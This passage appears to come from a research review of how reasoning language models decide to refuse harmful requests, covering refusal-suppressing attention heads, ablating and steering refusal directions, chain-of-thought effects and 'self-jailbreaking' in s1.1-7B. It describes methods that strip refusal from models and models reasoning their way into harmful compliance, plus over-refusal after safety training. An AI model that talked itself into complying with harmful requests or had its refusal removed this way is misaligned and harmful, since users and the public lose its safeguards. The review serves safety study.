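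However, the result depends on the new replies being proper refusals. The share of harmful outputs also falls if a model misunderstands the request, rambles, or starts to refuse everything. Yin and colleagues removed at most 3% of heads when generating text because removing many can make generation collapse, so removing 3% could plausibly do some damage. Two useful controls would be removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers and counting how many harmless requests the altered model refuses.

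Son and colleagues give an example of the first kind of check in their work on refusals of questions that a model cannot answer. They concluded that the effect of ablating heads was concentrated in the heads they had selected for alignment with the relevant direction, and was not a general consequence of losing attention heads. Yin and colleagues do not mention a comparison with random heads.

They do discuss other weaknesses of the method. A head's output usually mixes directions that serve several tasks, so removing the head may harm abilities unrelated to safety. Models also show self-repair, in which the remaining components partly make up for a missing one, so ablation can understate how much a component matters. The study also focuses on attention heads and largely leaves out the other main component of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Son and colleagues found that MLPs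 in late layers contribute to the signals that separate one kind of refusal from another, so some of the fall could come from MLPs.

Rather than suppress refusal, the heads might carry the plan for an answer from the thinking to the first token of the reply. They would then push the probe towards compliance whenever the plan is to comply. Without them, the model would have a harmful request and no plan for answering it, and might refuse for that reason. Removing the heads should make answers to harmless requests worse if they carry plans, but should make little difference to those answers if they only suppress refusal.

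### Training on the examples with the largest drop

Removing heads is awkward in practice, so Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose data for further safety training. For each candidate request they computed a misalignment score:

MS = *I* − *I′*

*I* is the highest refusal score during the thinking, and *I′* is the score just before the answer. The three cases below use invented numbers to show what the score selects.

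| Request | Highest score in thinking | Final score | MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses throughout | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Score is high, then falls | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Score is low throughout | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The method picks requests like the one in the second row. It skips requests that the model already refuses and harmful requests that never raise the score.

The researchers compared training on all 40,000 candidate examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset that contains plain and disguised harmful requests, with training on three selections from them. The first used keyword matching to find unsafe cases, the second used LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the third took the 700 examples with the largest misalignment scores. The table shows the results for the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models.

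| Model | Training data | Examples | Harmful outputs, JailbreakBench | Harmful outputs, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None (starting model) | 0 | 32.0% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 8B | Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 40.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama 8B | Keyword selection | 21,566 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 40.8% | 40.9% |
| Llama 8B | LlamaGuard selection | 5,616 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 40.8% | 40.5% |
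| Llama 8B | Largest drop | 700 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 7B | None (starting model) | 0 | 31.2% | 38.0% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Full set | 40,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Keyword selection | 21,566 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen 7B | LlamaGuard selection | 5,616 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 43.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 7B | Largest drop | 700 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

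Training on 1.7% of the data reduced harmful outputs on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a point or less, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on the full set. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, showed no clear pattern. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so differences of two or three points between the trained versions mean little.

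The small set's clearest disadvantage was with the Qwen model on WildJailbreak, where 6.0% of outputs were harmful, compared with 1.0% after full training. Disguised requests may explain the gap. If a disguise works because the model does not detect the harm, the request never raises the refusal score, so selecting examples by the size of the drop will leave out the ones most needed for training.

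The success of the 700 examples is limited support for the cliff. The baselines did not include a random draw of 700 from the same dataset, so it is hard to judge how much the selection contributed. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) repaired the same two distilled models with STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples selected without using the cliff. Harmful outputs on StrongReject fell from 37.3% to 0.3% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 0.2% in the Qwen model. So a small safety set can be enough to repair these models, even if it is chosen without measuring their activations.

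STAR-1 training also had a drawback that the four tests used by Yin and colleagues would not detect. On XSTest, which checks mainly whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the error rate rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 41.6% in the Qwen model. Without a similar test, there is no way to tell whether the 700 examples restored the models' judgement or made them refuse more in general.

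The smaller loss on MMLU-Pro may also be due to less training, which usually changes a model less, whichever examples it uses. The training made one pass over 700 examples with four per update, for a total of 175 updates. The full set would take 10,000 updates at the same settings.

The keyword baseline may have been at a disadvantage too. Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled 50 of the distilled Llama's replies by hand and found that matching stock phrases caught only 36% of its refusals. If the keyword rule missed a similar share, it would have marked many safe replies as unsafe, which could partly explain why it selected more than half of the dataset.

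### Recognising harm or intending to refuse

In the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every compliant answer followed a harmless one. A probe can separate the two groups by detecting harm, a coming refusal, or a mixture of both. It could also rely partly on differences in wording between AdvBench and UltraChat, as the tests of harmfulness probes on an untrained OLMo network showed. Zhao and colleagues could separate harmfulness from refusal only because they included harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

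The problem is worse on the plateau, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe at one position and applied it at thousands of others. A toy example shows how it could produce a cliff in a model that never intended to refuse. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model is representing something harmful, and the second is 1 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if not. Training on the two groups might give the two numbers equal weight:

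*p*(refusal) = σ(4 × harm + 4 × refusal − 4)

| Position | Harm | Refusal | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, harmful and refused | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Training example, harmless and answered | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Middle of thinking about a harmful request | 1.5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| End of that thinking, about to comply | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |

The probe is nearly perfect on its training data. While the model thinks about a dangerous subject, the harm number alone is high enough to produce a high score. When the model starts writing the answer, the harm number falls and lowers the score, even though the refusal number has been 0 throughout. In this example, the plateau reflects recognition of harm, and the drop occurs without any refusal being suppressed.

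The refusal cliff may be a longer version of what Cao and colleagues saw in weakened chat models. In those models, recognition of harm was still present at the end of the request, but the signal nearest the answer faded.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small study of a medical language model. The researchers translated the model's internal signals into words as it handled 20 overtly unsafe clinical requests. It refused 14 and complied with 6. Safety concern appeared in both groups, but refusal language appeared at the output stage in all 14 refused cases and in none of the other 6. So in those 6 cases the model represented a safety problem but never formed a refusal to be suppressed. Six cases from one model don't establish what happens in the distilled DeepSeek models, but they show that concern without any intention to refuse is possible.

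The obvious remedy is to label activations by what the model went on to do. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, did this for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They had four classifiers vote on whether each final answer was a refusal, and compared refused with answered requests separately among the harmful and the harmless prompts. At each point in the thinking they measured how far apart the two groups were:

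*J* = (distance between the groups' average activations)² / (variance within the groups)

In every model, *J* was high at the first thinking token, low through the middle of the thinking, and high again at the end, which is nearly the opposite of a plateau. Yin and colleagues' probe detects a strong intention to refuse in the middle of the thinking, but that is where requests that end in refusal are hardest to tell apart from requests that end in compliance. A signal present in both groups would produce this pattern, and recognition of harm is an obvious candidate.

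The high value at the start also fits poorly with late suppression, because the two groups already differ before the model has written any of its thinking. Still, *J* could be low in the middle simply because activations there depend heavily on the next word, which raises the variance within each group and so lowers *J* even if the distance between the averages stays the same. The two studies also use mostly different models, and the one they share, Phi-4-Reasoning, is one of those without much of a cliff.

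Yin and colleagues trained their probe at the final token of the thinking, where it seems to respond to something closer to the coming answer than the harmful topic alone. If it detected only a harmful topic, its score should stay high there, since the request is just as harmful as before, but the score falls. The head ablations confirm that changing the model at that token can change what it does. The main doubt is whether a high score on the plateau means the same as a high score at the end.

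The final score may also understate refusal. The refusals in the probe's training data all contained a stock phrase near the start, so the probe may have learned to detect a coming apology. The hand-labelled replies suggest that only about a third of the distilled Llama's refusals use such phrases. If so, the final score could be low before refusals worded differently, and the average cliff would look deeper than the real loss of refusal. Retraining the probe on refusals labelled by a classifier, and including harmful requests in the non-refusal class when the model answered them, would deal with both problems.

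### A drop at the first thinking token

*First Token Matters* cites the refusal cliff but places the critical drop at the start of the thinking rather than the end. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B with chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they removed the attention heads that matter most for starting a refusal and recorded how the activations on harmful requests changed. Reversing that change gave them a refusal vector for each layer. They then projected the chat and distilled models' activations onto these vectors, token by token.

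While the distilled models read a harmful request, their refusal signal stayed partly aligned with that of their chat counterparts. At the first generated token, the signal fell sharply in the distilled models but remained strong in the chat models. The gap between the two models widened at that token by 189% of the signal's average size for the Llama pair, 100% for Qwen 14B and 20% for Qwen 7B.

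This drop is even easier to explain without suppression. A chat model that refuses starts by writing something like "I'm sorry". The distilled models nearly always start their thinking with "Okay" or "Alright", and the researchers found that the last layers pushed down the opening words of refusals whether or not the model went on to refuse. They also chose the heads by their effect on whether the next word was "Sure" or "I". The signal from a vector obtained this way should fall whenever the model is about to write "Okay". The signal also dropped on harmless prompts in the distilled Llama.

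*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) shows that the reply format can strongly affect such measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations on questions about hazardous knowledge aligned more closely with the refusal direction when the model was asked for a free-form answer and refused than when it was asked for a single letter. In Qwen3-8B, the difference was close to zero and was based on few examples.

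When Yang, Yu and colleagues added the refusal vectors at the first token, harmful outputs on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in the distilled Qwen 7B and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the distilled Llama. A stronger signal at that point is therefore enough to prevent many harmful answers. This doesn't establish that the weak signal caused them, because adding a refusal vector can make a model refuse regardless of why it would otherwise have complied.

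The same vectors are more useful as evidence about inheritance. On JailbreakBench, steering towards refusal lowered harmful outputs from 45% to 21% in the distilled Llama and from 59% to 27% in the distilled Qwen 7B. Steering away from refusal raised them to 75% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. These published results show that refusal vectors from Llama Instruct transfer to the distilled Llama and work in both directions. The two models' shared base model is a likely reason for the overlap. But the researchers subtracted the vectors instead of ablating them, and obtained them by removing heads, so the result cannot be compared directly with the ablation tests on Llama's chat models.

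The starting rates also differ between the two studies. Yin and colleagues found harmful outputs on 32.0% and 31.2% of JailbreakBench requests in the same two models, compared with 45% and 59% here. Different judges or text-generation settings could explain the difference, but the absolute rates from the two papers should not be compared directly.

### What the reasoning models looked like before

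Yin and colleagues compared finished reasoning models with each other, not with the checkpoints those models came from, so they cannot say whether reasoning training created the refusal suppression heads, strengthened heads that already lowered the refusal score, or left the heads unchanged and altered only the text they attend to. These possibilities have different implications for persistence. In the last case, the weights that control refusal might have hardly changed, and the drop in the refusal score before the answer would come from the thinking text.

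Researchers could test this with public models. They could take the thinking that the distilled Llama wrote before complying, give it to the Llama base model and Llama Instruct as text to read, and score the same heads at the closing tokens. If those heads lowered the refusal score in the base model too, reasoning training did not create them. Each model would need its own probe, since a probe from the distilled model might fail in another model for unrelated reasons. A base model that rarely refuses would supply few refusals for training its probe.

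## Open reasoning models: whether the written reasoning decides the refusal

If a model's refusal score falls because of what it has written in its thinking, different chains of thought from the same prompt should sometimes lead to different answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested this in four reasoning models: the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wanted to find out when a model commits to refusing. A chat model has to do so by the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model could do so while reading the prompt, partway through its thinking, or as it moves from thinking to answering.

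### Fixing the chain of thought

The researchers collected 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, from five public benchmarks. Because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of these, the researchers added 500 borderline prompts for this test. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, for up to 25 answers to each prompt.

GPT-OSS-20B scored every answer without seeing the thinking, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer to the request. Although it was also one of the four models under test, its scores on 200 sample answers were close to those of GPT-4o-mini.

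For each prompt, the researchers then compared the standard deviation of all its scores with the standard deviation of the scores after one fixed chain, averaged over the chains. In this invented example, each prompt has two chains with four answers each.

| Prompt | Scores after chain A | Scores after chain B | Spread over all answers | Average spread within a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
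| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For prompt 1, the chain determines the outcome. For prompt 2, holding the chain fixed makes no difference, so the outcome must depend on something after the thinking. Prompt 3 is uninformative because the refusal could have been determined before the thinking began, or both chains could have led to it. The model samples its chains at random from the same prompt, so a difference in outcome between chains is an effect of their text, much as in a randomised trial.

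| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers | Spread with the chain fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Fixing the chain halved the spread in the distilled DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B.

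These averages probably overstate the effect, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be smaller than that of 25 for statistical reasons alone. If a model complies with a prompt one time in ten, whatever it writes in its thinking, the expected standard deviation is about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five, a reduction of 38% even though the chain has no effect. That is as large as the reduction in Qwen3-8B, although the bias depends on the mix of prompts. Shuffling each prompt's answers at random among its chains would show how much of the reduction is real.

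Individual prompts are better evidence. Every model had some that behaved like prompt 1. On one such prompt, the distilled Llama's five reasoning chains had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers for each chain had the same score. If each answer were a coin flip, all ten would agree only about once in 500 tries, and five chains in a row would practically never show such agreement. So on some prompts the written reasoning clearly decides whether the model refuses.

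### Settled by the first sentence

To find out when this happens, the researchers sampled 32 prompts for each of two models from those with a large overall spread but almost none within a chain. They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish its thinking and answer ten times from each cut. If the ten answers agree, the text up to the cut has already settled the outcome.

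In the distilled Llama, the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain and often disappeared after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole chain.

The researchers then took opening sentences from the distilled Llama's reasoning chains and had the model continue from each one 15 times. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one prompt, five such openings produced average scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98.

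The same openings had similar effects in the distilled Qwen. Of the 28 openings the paper reports across six prompts, 23 had average scores on the same side of 0.5 in both models. With the other five, the Llama model mostly refused and the Qwen model mostly complied. The two models were distilled from different parent models, but both were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned from that text to associate certain openings with refusing or complying. If so, part of what controls refusal in the distilled Llama came from distillation, even if its internal directions came from the base model.

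Alternatively, some wordings may lead more naturally to a refusal in any model trained on human text. Giving the same openings to the Llama base model, or to a reasoning model with a different teacher, would help separate the two explanations. Yamaguchi and colleagues did neither. They also did not test the Qwen model's openings on the Llama model, or any openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

They suggest that distillation may explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, because a student model can learn to imitate the form of deliberation without the deliberation affecting its answer. They acknowledge that the models also differ in size. The prompts differ too. GPT-OSS-20B refuses nearly everything that is plainly harmful, so the prompts it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers tend to be borderline, such as a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. The published examples for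 the distilled Llama are mostly openly harmful. Models may simply take longer to decide whether to refuse borderline requests. Testing both models on the same prompts would be difficult because few prompts would get mixed answers from both.

Yang, Yu and colleagues provide separate evidence that the opening of the thinking matters in the distilled models. When they made it start with a single safety-related word, harmful outputs on StrongReject fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen model. Longer safety-related openings, of up to eight tokens, were not consistently better.

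### How often the thinking matters

On most prompts, thinking does not change whether the model refuses. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. Where it changed, thinking tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, but it tended to make GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason over written safety policies, refuse more.

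Ri and colleagues could also predict whether the model would refuse from activations at the first token of the thinking. Their probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a refused prompt above an answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. A probe given only the first word did little better than chance.

The chain may still affect the refusal, because the probe had only one chain per prompt and could succeed by learning which prompts the model usually refuses. It could not distinguish two chains for the same prompt that start with the same word, because the activations at that word are identical. The distilled Llama nearly always starts with one of a few words, so when its chains for a prompt lead to different answers, the difference usually has to arise later, as the model samples the rest of its first sentence.

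Ri and colleagues report that outcomes are mostly fixed after the first 20% of the thinking. They cut chains at various lengths and sampled eight final answers after each cut. If a share *q* of those answers are refusals, their measure of how unsettled the outcome remains is:

*V* = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

*V* is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when they all agree. After 20% of the thinking, the average *V* was below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a 95–5 split gives 0.19.

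That includes GPT-OSS-20B, which settled gradually in the other experiment. The results probably differ because Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, most of which the model treats the same way every time, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the few prompts on which the model's chains disagree. An average close to zero can hide a small group of prompts that stay unsettled for much longer.

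Text that looks like deliberation usually has little effect on the answer. In 15% to 34% of reasoning chains, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. The switches that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text.

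In another family of models, s1, the thinking seems to add information throughout. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes to predict whether the final answers of two s1 models would be safe. The probes' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose steadily from 50 before any thinking to between 75 and 80 at the end. The probes test prediction rather than cause, and a safe answer is not always a refusal, but the result suggests that the outcome is not always settled early in reasoning models.

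### Ablating directions from the prompt and the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues next tested whether a single direction still controls refusal in these models. They compared prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, all from the same harmful and borderline set. This grouped the prompts by the model's behavior, but the refused prompts were probably still more harmful on average.

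They computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt. They computed another from the average activation over all the thinking tokens, comparing chains that always led to refusal with chains that never did. In each case, they ablated the direction at every layer and token.

The table shows average scores on 24 prompts that all four models always refused before ablation, and the share of 487 test prompts that counted as refused.

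| Model | Score on 24 prompts, reasoning direction | Score on 24 prompts, prompt direction | Refused before ablation | Refused, reasoning direction ablated | Refused, prompt direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

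The researchers conclude that ablation works less reliably than it did in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. The results on the 24 prompts clearly show this, with average scores for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B staying well below 1. Ablation looks much stronger on the full test set, where the fall in refusals from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B is about what one would expect in a chat model. This is partly because the researchers counted a prompt as refused only if its average score was below 0.4, so a prompt that the model still refused in half of its attempts could count as not refused.

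Some of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent resistance to ablation comes from damage to its reasoning. When the researchers ablated the prompt direction, 40% of the model's chains on the 24 prompts never finished, often because it looped or wrote gibberish, and each of these counted as a score of 0. The chains that finished averaged about 0.94. So the direction strongly affects refusal in this model, but coherent reasoning also depends on it, or on something that overlaps with it.

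Ablating the reasoning direction also typically lowered scores on three reasoning benchmarks, by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas ablation barely changed most chat models' scores. One of the three benchmarks is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so its results are noisy. Long reasoning may also magnify small errors that would not matter in a short answer. Ablating a random direction of the same kind would show how much of the loss is specific to refusal.

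In the distilled Llama, the reasoning direction worked far better than the prompt direction, which fits the idea that this model's thinking controls its refusals. In the other three models, the prompt direction did slightly better on the 24 prompts. The cosine between the two directions was generally low, so more than one direction seems to contribute. But activations at the end of a prompt differ in many ways from activations averaged over hundreds of words of reasoning, and those differences could also explain the low cosine.

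### Changing the reasoning and the activations separately

In a normal run, changing the activations during the thinking also changes what the model writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues separated the two effects in the distilled Llama. They computed a refusal direction from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones, then steered against it on 100 other harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering.

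| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | No | 48% |

Steering worked much better once the original reasoning was removed, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed to refusal. It worked best when the model could write new reasoning under steering. The researchers then gave this new reasoning to the unsteered model, which complied with 48% of the requests. They say in their abstract that the text retains 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate itself, about half of 94%.

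Yang, Meier and colleagues infer that both the activations and the written reasoning carry refusal. The table supports this, because changing either one alone reversed between 39% and 48% of refusals, and changing both reversed nearly all. The combined effect is only slightly larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is 87 percentage points. This could happen if the text and the activations both contribute to a single push towards refusal, and requests differ in how much of that push must be removed before the model complies.

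Without steering, the activations at the answer depend entirely on the prompt and the text so far, so they do not hold a separate decision. The unsteered model still refused 52% of requests when it was given the regenerated reasoning, so it must have been responding to something in the prompt, most likely the harmful request itself. The original reasoning and the request both make refusal more likely, and either can sometimes be enough to cause it.

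The paper gives no compliance rate for the model with neither reasoning nor steering, so the 70% for removed reasoning has no useful baseline. If the model complied with some requests just because its reasoning was removed, the 70% would overstate the effect of steering. The rates also appear to be the highest across the layers the researchers tried, measured on the same 100 requests. Their classifier labelled 16% of refusals as compliance in a hand-checked sample, so small differences mean little, such as the one between the 43% they obtained with a direction from the end of the thinking and the 39% with the direction from the prompt.

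The starting rate is also puzzling. The test requests came from JailbreakBench, and two other groups found that the same model produced harmful outputs on 32% and 45% of that benchmark's requests. Yang, Meier and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token, which may explain part of the difference.

Their direction may also partly represent harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues separated from refusal in chat models. Steering against it could make the model treat the request as harmless, and the new reasoning would follow from that judgement. The 94% compliance would then be stronger evidence about how the model recognises harm than about how it decides to refuse.

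### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction explicit in a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. It combines steering with changes to the written reasoning and finds three separable directions.

| Direction | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmfulness of the request before any thinking | Smooth changes in behaviour, but loss of ability at high strengths |
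| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning fits the prompt | Immediate compliance in one direction, repeated second-guessing in the other |
| Refusal | Refusal itself | Endless deliberation |

Of the three directions, the refusal direction separates its two classes most clearly, but steering along it does not reliably control refusal. The endless deliberation resembles the loops in GPT-OSS-20B after ablation, so interfering with a refusal direction may disrupt thinking in both models.

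The mismatch direction could help explain how text and activations combine. In the paper's interpretation, the model forms an early signal of harm, writes its reasoning, and then compares the two, with the mismatch signal controlling whether the reasoning overrides the early signal. In support of this, the model still refused some harmful requests when either the reasoning or the mismatch signal was changed alone, but stopped refusing them when both were changed. Similarly, in the distilled Llama, changing both the text and the activations had by far the largest effect.

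GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning can also change its decision in either direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, started the model's thinking with text that argued for either refusing or answering. Text in favour of refusing made it refuse all 7 harmless requests tested. Text in favour of answering reversed 6 of 10 refusals of harmful requests, and 5 of the same 10 in a repeat. The samples are tiny, but they show that such text can sometimes, though not always, overturn the model's first assessment of a request.

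### Whether refusal has moved

The evidence suggests that the written reasoning can decide whether a model refuses on some prompts, and makes refusal more or less likely on many more. Refusal directions still have large effects in all four of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, so reasoning training has not moved refusal out of the activations and into the text.

None of these studies compares a reasoning model with the checkpoint it came from, so they cannot show that reasoning training moved the point where refusal is decided. A chat model's reply also depends heavily on its own first words, and base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. A reasoning model's first words are the start of its thinking, so the distilled Llama's dependence on its opening sentence could be the same behaviour, produced by the same mechanism, occurring in the thinking instead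 of the reply.

To test this, researchers could apply the same sampling design to a chat model, treating the first sentence of its reply as the chain of thought. They could then compare the chat model with a reasoning model trained from it, for example Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with s1.1-7B. If the first sentence settled the outcome equally often in both, reasoning training would have changed little except where the deciding words appear.

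### Early settling and the late drop

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often determines the outcome in the distilled Llama, while Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the same model stays high until the last few tokens of the thinking. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different quantities. The table uses invented numbers for a chain that ends in compliance.

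| Quantity | After the first sentence | Halfway through | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal if the model continues thinking | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of refusal if the model must answer immediately | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Probe's refusal score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the first quantity by letting the model finish thinking after each cut. Yin and colleagues measured the third throughout the thinking, and estimated the second when they cut the thinking short and found more refusals. All three rows can be true of the same chain of thought. The opening sentence can start the model on reasoning that reliably ends in compliance, even if the model would have refused had it stopped thinking sooner.

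The low value of *V* after 20% of the thinking does not rule this out, because it shows only that answers after the same cut agree with each other. A model that always refused when interrupted early and always complied when it finished would have a *V* of zero at both points. The comparison with thinking turned off is more informative, and in that comparison thinking tended to increase compliance in three of the four models.

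The studies also used different prompts. Yin and colleagues averaged over harmful requests in general, including many that the model answered. Yamaguchi and colleagues used prompts on which the model's chains of thought conflicted, and Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that the model refused. This may explain why removing the thinking appears to have opposite effects. Cutting a chain short makes refusal more likely when the chain is leading towards an answer, while removing a chain that supports refusing makes the refusal easier to reverse.

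The accounts conflict over what the plateau means. Yin and colleagues describe the model as intending to refuse until late in its thinking. But the model can't be on course to refuse on prompts where the first sentence already makes compliance nearly certain. On those prompts, the plateau could mean that the model would refuse if it had to answer at that moment, or only that it still recognises the request as harmful.

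Researchers could settle this with the distilled Llama. They would take prompts for which some of its chains end in refusal and others in compliance, cut each chain after every sentence, and record all three quantities at each cut. If the chains that end in compliance produce refusals when cut early, the thinking overrides a working refusal, and the late drop marks the end of that process. If they produce compliance from the first sentence onwards while the probe's score stays high, the probe is detecting harm, and there was no refusal left to suppress.

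## s1.1-7B: how training on harmless reasoning problems led to compliance with harmful requests

*Self-Jailbreaking*, by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, attributes s1.1-7B's compliance to the model's own reasoning, which makes the request seem less harmful to it. This differs from one reading of the refusal cliff, in which the model still recognises the harm but something suppresses its refusal. The chat model that s1.1-7B came from is public, so Yong and Bach could compare refusals before and after reasoning training, which few studies of reasoning models do.

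A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In self-jailbreaking, the user makes a plainly harmful request without any trick, and the model writes its own justification for answering, often after noting that the request is harmful.

### A thousand reasoning problems

s1.1-7B started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper calls this its "base model", but only in the sense of a starting point, since it is a chat model that already refused harmful requests. The new training was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 problems with written reasoning. In *s1*, the paper behind the original dataset, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues chose the problems for difficulty, diversity and quality. The model page from simplescaling, which released s1.1, explains that its reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Google's Gemini. So s1.1-7B is also distilled from DeepSeek-R1,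 but on a tiny fraction of the data behind DeepSeek's own distilled models.

Yong and Bach gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. After training, the rate was 60% to 95%, with s1.1-7B at 80.2%.

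The scoring is strict, because a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail gets a 2. Using a different judge, Yang, Yu and colleagues found harmful outputs on fewer than half of the StrongReject requests in the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, which both scored at least 60% here. Yong and Bach also fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, which is short for models like these. But strict scoring should have raised the parent's rate too, so it can't explain the rise from under 5% to 80%.

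The before-and-after comparison is less reliable for some of the other models. The paper lists Llama 3.1 as the starting point of the distilled Llama, but the base model refuses too rarely to have kept its compliance with harmful requests below 5%. The baseline was presumably the chat version, which was trained from the same base model as the distilled Llama. The paper describes Nvidia's Nemotron model as trained only by reinforcement learning, but a footnote says it was built from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so it may have become compliant before the reinforcement learning. UniReason is better evidence that reinforcement learning alone can weaken refusal, because its developers trained it from Qwen3 14B by that method on about 47,000 mathematics problems.

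### Which part of the training weakened refusal

Yong and Bach searched s1.1-7B's training data for the phrases the model often used to justify itself and found none of them. The model did not simply copy its justifications from that data, so something more general about the training must have produced them.

Harmless mathematics alone is probably not enough to weaken refusal; the effect seems to depend on the model and the details of the training. When Cao and colleagues trained chat models on GSM8K, a dataset of short math word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing harmful requests, but OLMo-2-13B's rate of compliance with them rose by 23 to 35 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after GSM8K training. Both studies used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so their different results for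 Llama probably come from other settings or from how they measured safety.

The s1.1 dataset is small, but weakening refusal may not take many examples. In the runs where refusal eventually weakened, Cao and colleagues found that 200 examples were enough to halve the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last template token. By then, compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 points, and it eventually rose by 22.

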